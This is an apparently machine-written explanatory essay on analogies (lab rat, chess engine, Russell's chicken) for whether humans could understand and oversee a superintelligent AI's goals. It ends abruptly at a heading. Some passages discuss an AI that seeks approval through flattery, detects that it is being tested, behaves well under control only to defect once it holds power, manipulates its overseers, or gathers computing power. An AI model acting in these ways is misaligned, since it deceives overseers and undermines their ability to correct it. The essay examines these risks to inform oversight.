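# Analogies for human understanding and oversight of a more capable AI system's goals

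## The analogies and how to test them

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the position of humans beside a more intelligent machine to something familiar. They usually mean a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly every domain. Nobody has lived alongside one, so much of the discussion relies on comparisons, and five are used repeatedly.

One analogy puts humans in the place of a laboratory rat, which runs a maze with no idea what the experimenter hopes to learn. Another has them play against a far stronger chess player, whose moves they cannot predict although they know the player is trying to win. In the ant comparison, ants try to instruct humans but can ask only for things that ants have concepts for. The gorilla comparison is about power. The survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, and people usually attribute that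 dependence to human intelligence. The guardianship comparison puts humans in the place of a child, or an adult under legal guardianship, whose guardian understands far more than they do but still owes them duties that other people can enforce.

People use these comparisons to argue that humans could not understand what a superintelligence was trying to achieve and that they could not control it, often without distinguishing the two claims. In ordinary life, understanding and control do not always go together. A householder may know what a burglar wants and still fail to stop him, while a rider can control a horse with only a vague idea of what it is thinking.

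### Goals, plans, actions and outcomes

A goal is the result a system directs its behaviour towards. A plan is the series of steps the system would take to reach that result, and an action is a single thing it does. The outcome is what happens, whether or not anyone aimed for it.

Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a certain book for his birthday. She plans to drive to the bookshop at lunchtime and hide the parcel in the boot of the car. The shop is shut, so she buys him a scarf instead. Her sister, who has heard only that she wants to get him the book, knows the goal but not how she will pursue it. A pedestrian who sees her turn left at the lights knows one action. A colleague who finds a note on her desk reading "12.30, Mill Street, then boot of car" knows the plan without the reason for it. A friend who notices the husband's new scarf the following week knows the outcome, but would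 be wrong if he inferred that she had set out to buy a scarf.

Knowing a system's actions, plan or goal gives some evidence about the other two, but that evidence can be weak or misleading. The claim that "humans would not understand the AI" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which of the three they would not understand. A rat in a maze experiences the experimenter's actions but doesn't know the goal, whereas a weak chess player knows the opponent's goal but not the plan.

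Oversight means observing and judging a system's behavior well enough to detect what needs correcting, while control is the ability to stop, correct or replace the system, whether or not anyone understands its reasoning. A patient facing an operation has control without much oversight, because she cannot judge the surgeon's technique but can refuse consent or find another surgeon. An off-duty pilot sitting among the passengers may have oversight without control. He can tell that the plane is approaching the runway too fast but can't do anything about it.

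The patient's veto is less useful if she cannot tell when to use it. Weak oversight likewise weakens control in practice, but does not eliminate it. Someone who argues that humans would lose control of a system because they cannot follow its reasoning would still need to show that they could not switch it off, for instance because the system would act to prevent them.

### How an argument by analogy works

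Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity of relations. The same relations hold in both cases, even if the things they relate are nothing alike. For the rat comparison to work, the rat's relation to the experimenter has to match the person's relation to the AI system, but the rat doesn't have to resemble the person.

In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts with a familiar source case S that resembles a disputed target case T in certain known respects. S has a further feature Q, so we conclude that T also has Q, or something like it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they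 resemble the Earth in such respects as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. The Earth was his source case, the other planets were his target, and life was Q.

Counting similarities is a bad way to judge such an argument, because a similarity can be real and have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

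In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard account of what is missing. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are the similarities between the source case and the target case, from vertical relations, which connect the shared features with the feature carried over inside each case. She held that an acceptable argument needs observable similarities between the cases, a causal connection inside the source case, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. Her example of a failure is the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid, which was fruitful until physicists found that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so on her account physicists had to abandon the analogy.

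Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things that have no observable properties. Benjamin Franklin guessed in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other respects, though he knew of no cause linking those respects to attraction by points. The word "essential" is also a problem, because which differences matter depends on what the argument is meant to establish.

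Paul Bartha's later account, from 2010, keeps the core and loosens the rest. He asks for a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature carried over, and for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference standing in the way. The disputed conclusions about AI concern things that would have causes, such as a loss of control, so Bartha's conditions come down to two questions:

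1. Does the shared feature cause the conclusion in the source case?
2. Does a known difference between the cases break that cause in the target case?

An example from astrobiology shows why these questions work better than judging overall resemblance. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that Mars might support simple life. Present-day Mars is colder than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but cold makes life less likely. Ancient Mars is therefore the better candidate, even though counting similarities would favor present-day Mars.

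The two questions are not a formal rule, and the philosopher John Norton doubts that one exists. He thinks each analogy rests on particular facts about the cases, which someone has to check. That seems right for AI, so the questions mostly help a reader decide which facts to look for. If an analogy fails, its conclusion may still be true for other reasons. A failed analogy can also be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats the finding that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI as a lesson in its own right.

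A successful analogy may raise the probability of a conclusion, or it may only show that the conclusion deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes these two kinds of plausibility and notes that many analogical arguments are meant to establish only the second, weaker kind. Much of the disagreement over AI analogies arises when someone uses an analogy to show that a conclusion is worth investigating and listeners take it as evidence that the conclusion is true.

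### Barnett's criticism and the replies

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, objected to most of the analogies then in use because people constantly mistake them for arguments and speakers often intend them as arguments. Comparing AI to aliens, an engineered virus or the sorcerer's apprentice gives the audience the impression that somebody has a specific and credible model of how advanced AI will behave. Barnett thought that in most cases no such model exists.

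Barnett also accused people of choosing analogies selectively. His main example came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is cute when small but can tear off its keeper's face when grown. Barnett asked why the comparison used a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that misaligned AI is logically possible, but not that it shows misalignment is likely, and he suspected that the choice of animal had determined the conclusion.

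Barnett named three legitimate uses of analogies. An analogy can explain a new concept, illustrate an idea by putting a picture in someone's head, or serve as one example in a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate a base rate (how often something happens). He thought an analogy could be good for explaining or illustrating and still be a bad argument. The base-rate use is an argument, but a weak one unless someone searches for every relevant case and keeps those that contradict the preferred conclusion. For example, a person estimating how often a more capable group displaces a less capable one would have to count the times it did not.

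One reply was that Barnett's argument was misdirected, because an analogy is good or bad relative to the specific point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and readers don't object that a field is not made of string. Similarly, future AI will resemble aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and differ from each in others. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is "really" more like an alien or a dog.

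Barnett largely agreed, and said that he was objecting to uneven treatment. In his experience, comparing AI with domesticated animals met much more resistance than comparing it with aliens, which nobody has ever met. A defender of the alien comparison had a partial answer: people who call AI "alien" openly admit their ignorance, whereas comparing it with familiar systems encourages people to assume that familiar patterns will continue. Barnett doubted that the word was so neutral, since it makes many people think of Hollywood invaders.

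Other critics questioned whether anyone can avoid analogies when discussing machines that do not exist yet. Barnett had said he expected AI systems to be born into human society and grow up integrated with it. A critic pointed out that this description sounds reassuring because it evokes raising children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument, which is fair, but the exchange still shows how easily writers use analogies even when they mean to avoid them.

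The most practical suggestion was to present rival analogies in pairs, giving the one that fits one's own view and a plausible competitor, then explaining why the first is better or where AI falls between them. Pairing works well with the causal test, as Barnett's two animals show. A hand-reared chimpanzee is dangerous as an adult because rearing leaves its inherited dispositions largely in place. A retriever is usually safe because breeders changed dogs' inherited dispositions by choosing which ones to breed over many generations. Neither animal settles the issue, but people can investigate whether training an AI system works more like rearing or more like breeding. Training changes the system's internal workings directly, and developers choose which versions to keep, which supports the comparison with breeding. But breeders could watch each generation of adult dogs living among people before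 breeding the next, while a developer may have to judge a system before seeing it in the situations that matter most.

Choosing analogies selectively makes a base rate unreliable, because the estimate depends on which cases are counted. A single causal argument can still hold, since a speaker's reasons for picking gorillas don't affect whether the same cause operates in both the gorilla and human cases.

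### Research on AI metaphors

Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. One analogy in the group about relations compares AI to an animal. The comparisons with rats, ants and gorillas put humans in the animal's place instead.

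Maas argues that the choice of analogy affects policy, from which inventions attract investment to how courts rule. In lawsuits over image generators, for example, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Defenders of the technology compared them to an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests no copying. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style policies. Law and order still won a majority among the "virus" readers, but a smaller one.

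Public beliefs about AI are changing too. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked people in the United States for their own metaphors for AI, which included tools, assistants, genies and children. Over a year, AI's perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and its perceived warmth by 41%. These figures don't show what caused the change.

Two recent experiments do examine causes, and at first sight they disagree. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions, and otherwise gave the same information. Participants then rated how far the models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions,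 remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, though they did affect trust, among other things. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later replicated the main finding. It also found that the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

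Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little sign that human-like wording changes readers' opinions of AI. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with human-like wording ("how they think") or without it ("the mechanisms behind them"), and gave their opinions before and after. The 13 measures included responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. The pooled data favoured "no effect" on 12 of them and were inconclusive on the last. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The 815 participants came from an online panel of English speakers in the United States. They read the material in a single session, so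 the study cannot show what years of exposure might do.

The results are compatible because the teams varied different things. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the substance the same, while Chen and colleagues changed the account of what a language model is. Substance also changed opinion in an experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, where positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. A comparison between humans and gorillas also has substance, so it could plausibly shift opinion, but neither the video experiment nor the wording experiment tested such a comparison on its own. Beliefs about control may be harder to change than beliefs about minds, because even among people who read about catastrophe, the evidence for any change in their views on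 losing control of AI was inconclusive.

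## The experimental subject who cannot grasp the experimenter's aims

A rat can learn a lot about a maze without ever finding out what the experiment is for. How closely people facing a superintelligence would resemble the rat depends on what the rat is missing.

### What a maze animal can know

A rat would be in the same position as the mice in a recent maze experiment. In *Loss of GABA co-transmission from cholinergic neurons impairs behaviors*, researchers put each mouse at the foot of a T-shaped maze and gave it two minutes to find two sugar pellets. The pellets were always at the end of the right arm for about half the mice and at the end of the left arm for the rest. After four trials a day for seven days, the researchers blocked the arm where the mice had always started.

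Starting an animal from the opposite side of the maze shows what it has learned. An animal that has learned to turn right will turn right again and arrive in the arm that never held food, while one that has learned where the food is will turn left and go back to the familiar arm. Psychologists argued about which of these animals learn for much of the early twentieth century. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts that one camp thought animals link sights and textures to turning movements, and the other thought they form expectations and act on them, though on either view the animal learns something true about the maze.

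Mice can also learn rules they cannot see. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, 18 mice poked their noses into two ports to get water. Only one port worked at a time, giving water on nine pokes in ten, and the working port could change without any signal. Early in training, a mouse that had received many rewards at a port tolerated more failures before leaving it. By days 10 to 12, past rewards mattered much less, which suggests that the mice were now judging whether the working port had changed.

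An animal may also notice that people control what happens to it. In *Thinking Like a Rat* (2015), the philosopher Vinciane Despret cites research in which farm animals could use cues in their surroundings, or the people present, to predict which handling procedure was coming. She also reports a story from Michel Meuret, who studies grazing animals. Cows that were testing a new dry fodder stopped eating when they saw the next group get fresh grass. Meuret interpreted this as a sign that they expected to get some too.

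The mouse could not understand the purpose of the T-maze experiment. Some brain cells release two chemical messengers, acetylcholine and GABA, and the researchers wanted to know what happens to behaviour when those cells stop releasing GABA. A mouse has no concept of a brain cell or a chemical messenger. It also could not tell this aim from others by exploring the maze, because the pellets would be in the same place if the researchers were testing a drug or training a student.

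### Concealed and ungraspable aims

A human volunteer in a deception study doesn't know the experimenter's real aim but could understand it if told. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping him study how punishment affects learning. He asked them to give a "student" an electric shock for each wrong answer. The student was Milgram's accomplice, the shocks were fake, and Milgram was studying obedience. He could have explained all of this to the volunteers in one sentence. Researchers who deceive volunteers normally explain the real purpose afterwards, a step called debriefing that research ethics committees generally expect.

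Milgram's volunteers faced a concealed aim, meaning a goal they could have understood but were not told. The mouse lacks the concepts to understand the experimenter's goal even if told, which makes that goal an ungraspable aim.

Lacking a concept is different from lacking a language. If a volunteer speaks only Finnish, an interpreter can translate the debriefing. It also matters whether someone who lacks a concept could learn it. A well-read person in 1700 could not have understood an experiment on GABA, because nobody yet knew that cells release chemical messengers. That person could have followed it after a few years of teaching, but a mouse never could. Whether some aims are permanently beyond humans, as this one is beyond mice, is a separate dispute.

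### How human subjects respond to a concealed aim

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychologist Martin Orne argued that volunteers treat an experiment as a problem to solve, looking for its true purpose and then, often without realising it, behaving in ways that support the hypothesis. Orne called the cues they use "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

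To test whether hypnotised people are more obedient than others, Orne looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one attempt, each volunteer handed over his watch and received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, the volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for several hours. When Orne's team asked why, the volunteers said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

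That guess was nearly right. Orne wanted to know how long the subjects would continue, but they didn't know that his reason had to do with hypnosis. He described this work as highly informal, with only three or four people in each group.

A later experiment from Orne's laboratory gives better evidence. It imitated research on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds, but left out the deprivation. Volunteers sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The ten people in the control group were told they were controls and had no button. Both groups took tests before and after. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at his rather lenient 10% threshold. A combined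 test gave a p-value of 0.001. The volunteers were evidently responding to what they thought the experiment was about.

People who guess an experiment's aim do not always conform to it. Orne noticed that when the purpose was too obvious, volunteers tended to bias their behaviour against the hypothesis in an effort to be honest. He also saw a problem with asking volunteers afterwards what they thought the hypothesis was, since they might have inferred it from their own behaviour. His solution was to describe the whole procedure to other people from the same population, without running it, and ask them what it was for. If they guessed correctly, the procedure itself must have revealed the aim.

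An experimenter may believe that a study's aim is still hidden when the volunteers have worked it out. Volunteers know that admitting this would make their results useless, and the experimenter does not want to throw results away. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance", in which neither side presses the question of what the volunteer has worked out. People who test AI systems have a related difficulty when the system can tell it is being tested.

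Some of Milgram's volunteers may also have realised that he was deceiving them. About forty years later the journalist Ian Parker interviewed people who had taken part, and Despret reports that most said they had realised the experiment was rigged, since no university would let them electrocute someone. Some remembered looking towards the researchers behind the glass when the student screamed, and seeing them laughing or unconcerned. Despret acknowledges that these people had a strong motive to remember it that way but finds their explanations convincing, which seems too trusting of memories forty years old. But if they did see the researchers looking calm, that was good evidence that the shocks were fake, because researchers would hardly look on calmly while a man was really being electrocuted.

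### How animal subjects respond

Mice also investigate, but they investigate the task, not the purpose behind it. Caltech's *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought* describes an experiment in which mice wandered through a maze for seven hours with nobody present. After first finding the water, a mouse needed only about ten tries to learn the most direct route to it from its cage, which took six correct decisions.

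Kishore Kuchibhotla's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University trained mice to lick when they heard one tone but not another, and recorded neural activity in the part of the brain that handles hearing. According to the OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), these recordings showed that the mice had learned the rule within 20 to 40 tries. Laboratory mice usually seem to need hundreds or thousands. Yet the mice kept licking at the wrong times long after learning the rule. The researchers concluded that many of these errors were exploration, with the mice trying the other option to see what would happen.

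Kuchibhotla and his colleague Ziyi Zhu had already suspected this from behaviour alone. In their earlier experiment, mice turned a wheel left or right depending on a sound. Popular Science's *Lab mice might be doing their own experiments* reports that each mouse favoured one direction, but that this preference changed over many trials. When the researchers played only the sound for a mouse's preferred side, the mouse spent more time turning the wheel the other way. When they briefly stopped rewarding correct answers, the mice became more accurate, which they could hardly have done without knowing the rule.

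Other laboratories have found similar behaviour that is harder to interpret. Le (2023) studied mice in a task where the rewarded side reversed from time to time, and found that even expert mice kept switching between strategies. Some of their errors looked like simple lapses, because the mice went back to the unrewarded side after already switching to the rewarded one. In an account from MIT's Picower Institute, Le suggests that the mice may be checking whether the rules have changed. It is much harder to find out how sure a mouse was of an answer than to ask a person. According to *The Virtual-Environment-Foraging Task enables rapid training and single-trial metrics of rule acquisition*, researchers have therefore struggled to tell a mouse that misunderstands a task from one that is deliberately breaking the rule.

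Exploration does seem to help mice learn. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took between 3 and 18 days to learn the best route through a complicated maze, and those that explored more at the start generally took fewer days. But however well a mouse explores, it only gets better answers to questions such as whether a turn still brings food, which can reveal a hidden rule but not the concept of a chemical messenger.

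The experimenters also often misunderstood the animals. Rats like to touch the walls as they run, and Despret suggests they remember a route partly as a series of bodily sensations, such as turns, rough patches and damp. In a maze they have no choice but to follow the walls. An experimenter who times the run may think he is measuring learning in general, when the rat is dealing with a particular kind of building. Despret also describes a test in which chickens could press keys to make their cage larger or smaller, and settled on sizes close to those of commercial cages. The birds may have wanted that amount of space, or they may have wanted to stay near their neighbours. People were far more intelligent and still had trouble working out what these animals wanted, so greater intelligence does not guarantee an understanding of the less intelligent party.

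### Russell's chicken

The mice could at least test the rules they were curious about. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, described a chicken whose evidence never bore on the question that mattered. A man feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell was writing about induction, which is inferring future events from past ones. Repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same, and he wanted to separate that fact from the question of whether repetition gives them any good reason to.

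The chicken also shows why a long record of good treatment can say nothing about an aim. Suppose that the chicken considers two possibilities. Either the man is a kind keeper who wants it to live out its natural life, or he is a butcher who is fattening it. The chicken starts out 90% confident that he is kind. Both men would feed it every day, so each feeding has a probability of 1 whichever is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives this result after 1,000 feedings:

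P(kind | 1,000 feedings) = (0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

The chicken may well feel safer than it did on the first morning, but it has no grounds for feeling that way.

Repetition can be informative if the two aims predict even slightly different things. The original chicken learns nothing from it because its butcher never misses a feeding. Suppose instead that the butcher forgets to feed the chicken one day in a hundred, while the kind keeper never forgets. The chance that the butcher would get through 1,000 days without a miss is about 0.00004, so an unbroken record would cut the probability that the man is a butcher from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 200,000.

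A single observation of the right kind can do more than all the feedings. One morning the man puts the chicken on a set of scales. Suppose that a kind keeper would do this with a probability of 0.1 and a butcher with a probability of 0.8:

P(kind | weighing) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The chicken's confidence falls from 90% to 53% after one weighing. If it then lives well past the usual slaughter age, its confidence should rise again.

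A real chicken could not do this, partly because it knows nothing about butchers or scales and cannot grasp the aims of the poultry trade. But it can presumably fear being caught and killed, as it would by a fox, and a warning about that would be useful to it even without an explanation of the economics. A subject can therefore understand the consequences of an aim very well without being able to grasp the reasons for it. This matters for oversight because an overseer can sometimes detect harm without understanding the purpose behind it.

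*Concrete Problems in Human Safety*, a parody research paper by Little and King, puts a whole species in the chicken's position. It is written as if by mice who want to keep increasingly intelligent humans aligned with mouse values. The mice report that over the past 12 millennia, concentrations of easily accessible food have more than quadrupled, warm nesting sites have doubled and predators have become rarer than ever. One of their research problems is to make sure that human food-gathering "remains motivated by a desire to provide surplus food to mice".

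The joke is that people never stored the grain for the mice. People who store grain for themselves leave as much of it within reach of mice as people who love mice would, so the mice could not learn from thousands of years of harvests which kind they were living beside. They do have better evidence in the widespread reports of humans killing mice, which they mention but treat as a downside of an otherwise successful arrangement.

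The mice also find a way to discuss aims they can't grasp. They warn that a human might want to rearrange matter into forms of no obvious benefit to mice. This description would cover building a cathedral or running a GABA experiment, neither of which a mouse could describe, and it classifies the aim by its consequences for mice.

### Which kind of aim human overseers face

The aims that people worry about in present AI systems are mostly easy to understand. A good example comes from *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, so a chatbot might come to aim at being helpful or at getting people to say that it is helpful. The supplement argues that both aims fit the training data equally well. It also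 claims that today's systems are in fact learning to seek approval. That claim needs separate evidence, but the ambiguity is a problem even if the claim is wrong.

Both aims can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who has met a flatterer understands the difference. This suggests that human overseers are like Milgram's volunteers, who could understand the experimenter's aim once they were told, and unlike the rat, which could not. But the comparison fails at the debriefing, because Milgram knew what he was studying and could tell people afterwards, while the developers of an AI system may not know what aim their training produced. If they ask the system, its answer is a product of the same training, so its aim can be concealed even if nobody meant to hide it.

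As with the chicken, overseers need a situation in which the two aims lead to different behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a business plan that will clearly fail. A system that aims to help should say so, while a system that aims for approval has a reason to praise the plan. But if the testers reward frank criticism, a system that wants their approval will be frank too, and the test no longer separates the two aims. A computer program that looks correct but fails a month later, for example, would reveal more, as long as the system could not tell in advance that anyone would check.

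It may be impossible to test safely whether an AI system that behaves well while humans are in charge would still do so if it had the chance to take over. *AI safety seems hard to measure*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who had to judge his daughters' loyalty before he gave them his power. People would see good behaviour under human control in either case, just as the chicken would see its breakfast. They would learn the answer only once the system had power, when it might be too late to act on it.

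The case that humans could not grasp a superintelligence's aims is weaker than the rat comparison suggests. Yampolskiy claims in *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette* that nobody could consistently predict a superintelligent system's specific actions, even if they knew its ultimate goals. This concerns plans and actions, so the goals themselves could still be simple. A system could be better than any human at everything and still aim at something as plain as approval or electricity.

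The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discusses a problem closer to the rat's. He thinks a superintelligence will probably have options that human concepts fit badly, and points out that no human can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have imagined. The same is true of aims, since anyone who could fully describe an ungraspable aim would have shown that it was graspable. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and the rat example is only part of it. The example shows that one creature's aims can be beyond another's concepts, but not that this happens whenever one is much more intelligent, because a mouse can understand that a person wants to keep it away from the cheese.

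The better default assumption, even for superintelligence, is therefore that its aims are concealed, although parts of them might turn out to be ungraspable. This assumption affects oversight because it makes sense to look for observations that would reveal a concealed aim, whereas overseers would have to judge an ungraspable one by the effects they can recognise, as the parody's mice do.

### What keeps the rat in the maze

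The rat is helpless because the maze has walls and someone much larger put it inside. It would still be trapped if it understood brain chemistry. Russell's chicken would have gained from knowing the man's plans only if it could have left the yard. Milgram's and Orne's volunteers didn't know the real aim either, but they could have stood up and left. Failure to understand the experimenter does not cause the loss of control in the source case. Under the causal test for analogies, the comparison therefore gives no reason to expect that failing to understand an AI would cause people to lose control of it.

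Ignorance can still stop people from using the control they have. Orne's volunteers were free to stop adding up numbers and tearing up the sheets, and they had good reason to. They carried on because they assumed that the work had a legitimate purpose and that the experimenter knew what he was doing. Orne compared their compliance to the way some people obey their parents or doctors. Acquaintances who were asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while others who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" An overseer who assumes that a more capable system must have good reasons for what it does could likewise fail to use the off switch.

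## The chess opponent: knowing the goal without predicting the moves

A beginner playing a strong chess engine knows its goal, because its programmers built it to win and the rules define a win. She can also be almost certain that it will succeed, but she can't predict its next move. The laboratory rat was in the opposite position, since it experienced what the experimenter did but never learned why.

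### How certain the result is

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. Two players' ratings give an expected score for a game between them, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

The strongest human players have ratings of about 2,800. Against an engine with a rating of 3,600, such a player can expect:

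E = 1/(1 + 10^((3,600 − 2,800)/400)) = 1/(1 + 10^2) = 1/101 ≈ 0.01

Over a hundred games, that is about one point, from a single win or, more likely, two draws. A club player rated 1,600 is 2,000 points behind the engine and, by the formula, would score one point in roughly 100,000 games. This is only a rough guide, because hardly anyone plays serious games across such a gap, but it shows that the result becomes more certain as the difference in strength grows.

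The formula doesn't contain any moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want), wrote in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he was too weak a chess player to tell the former world champion Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. He would have guessed the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov was better was a prediction that Kasparov would win.

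Yudkowsky's everyday example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. If any of these is false, the prediction is unreliable.

A reader replied that a thermostat is predictable in the same way. If someone sets it to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader was right that the system doesn't have to be more intelligent than the person making the prediction. This kind of prediction works for any system that can reach a certain result and keeps adjusting its actions until it does. A more intelligent system can cope with more obstacles, which is why the engine still wins when the beginner tries something unusual.

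### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors have this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

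*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves herself. The programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves in their heads to build a program that played better than they did.

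Someone who can't predict a stronger chess opponent's moves can still predict that it will try to win. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* uses the term for being unsure of a smarter agent's actions but fairly sure of their outcome.

A spectator can be sure that Deep Blue will win a chess game without being sure which moves it will make. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. A spectator who knows nothing about openings can give each of the 20 legal first moves a probability of 5%, and she does something similar at every later turn. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using her probabilities, so her forecast for its next move is always the same as her forecast for Deep Blue's. Yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly, because she knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win. If she had unlimited computing power, she could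 use that knowledge to work out the moves themselves.

When RandomBlue plays a move that looks bad, the move is probably bad, and its opponent can expect to win sooner. But when Deep Blue plays a move that looks bad, its opponent has probably missed something.

Vinge's principle does not apply to every game. Two people who know the basic strategy of noughts and crosses will always draw, and a superintelligence could not beat either of them. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only if the machine can only play the game. A capable enough machine might use its circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

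### Plans that people would not recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot imagine all the options it might use there. In Arbital's example, a chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

An agent also doesn't have to be smarter overall to surprise a person. A program that is worse than a person at a task may still surprise them if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Surprising behaviour is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence.

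Strong cognitive uncontainability is a more serious obstacle. It occurs when an agent uses facts that people don't know to form strategies they wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but she wouldn't recognise from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because she doesn't know the physics behind it.

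But she knows what the air conditioner is for once someone tells her, even though she can't understand the plan, and she could feel the cold air if someone switched it on. Strong cognitive uncontainability is therefore different from having a goal that people can't grasp, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Plans like this seem most likely in what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls rich domains, where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions and people may not know some of the rules. The article counts human psychology as a rich domain, so an overseer might read an attempt to manipulate her and not recognise it.

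### What each position means for an overseer

An overseer in the chess player's position cannot approve each action by checking whether she would have done the same. If she vetoed every engine move she didn't understand, the engine would soon play only about as well as she does. She has to judge the system's goal, general method and results instead. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes Deep Blue's programmers deciding to run it on this basis. They knew how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively.

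Judging by results is easy in chess, because games are short, losing one does little harm and everybody agrees who won. It would be much harder with a system that manages a country's electricity supply, where a single bad result might be a blackout.

An overseer in the experimental subject's position can see what the system does but not why. Like Russell's chicken, she therefore needs a situation where different goals would lead to different actions.

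Overseers of advanced AI could be unable to predict the system's actions and also unsure of its goal. The chess comparison makes the second problem easy to overlook, because the beginner knows the engine's goal from the rules of chess and from how programmers built the engine, regardless of the gap in intelligence. The comparison is therefore a good reason to expect surprising actions from a superintelligence, but not to expect that people will know its goal.

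The analogy also hides the fact that the beginner loses because the rules put the engine's goal in direct conflict with hers, not only because the engine is more intelligent. If the same engine were advising her in a game against a friend, she would be just as bad at predicting its moves, but they would help her. She can also stop the game by closing the laptop, even when she is losing.

People might also learn something about a system without knowing its goal or its next action. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. An engineer who saw superconducting cables in it could infer that they carried electricity efficiently from one place to another, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Similarly, an overseer who noticed an AI system acquiring computing power would learn something important, whatever the system would use it for.

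### Yampolskiy's proof

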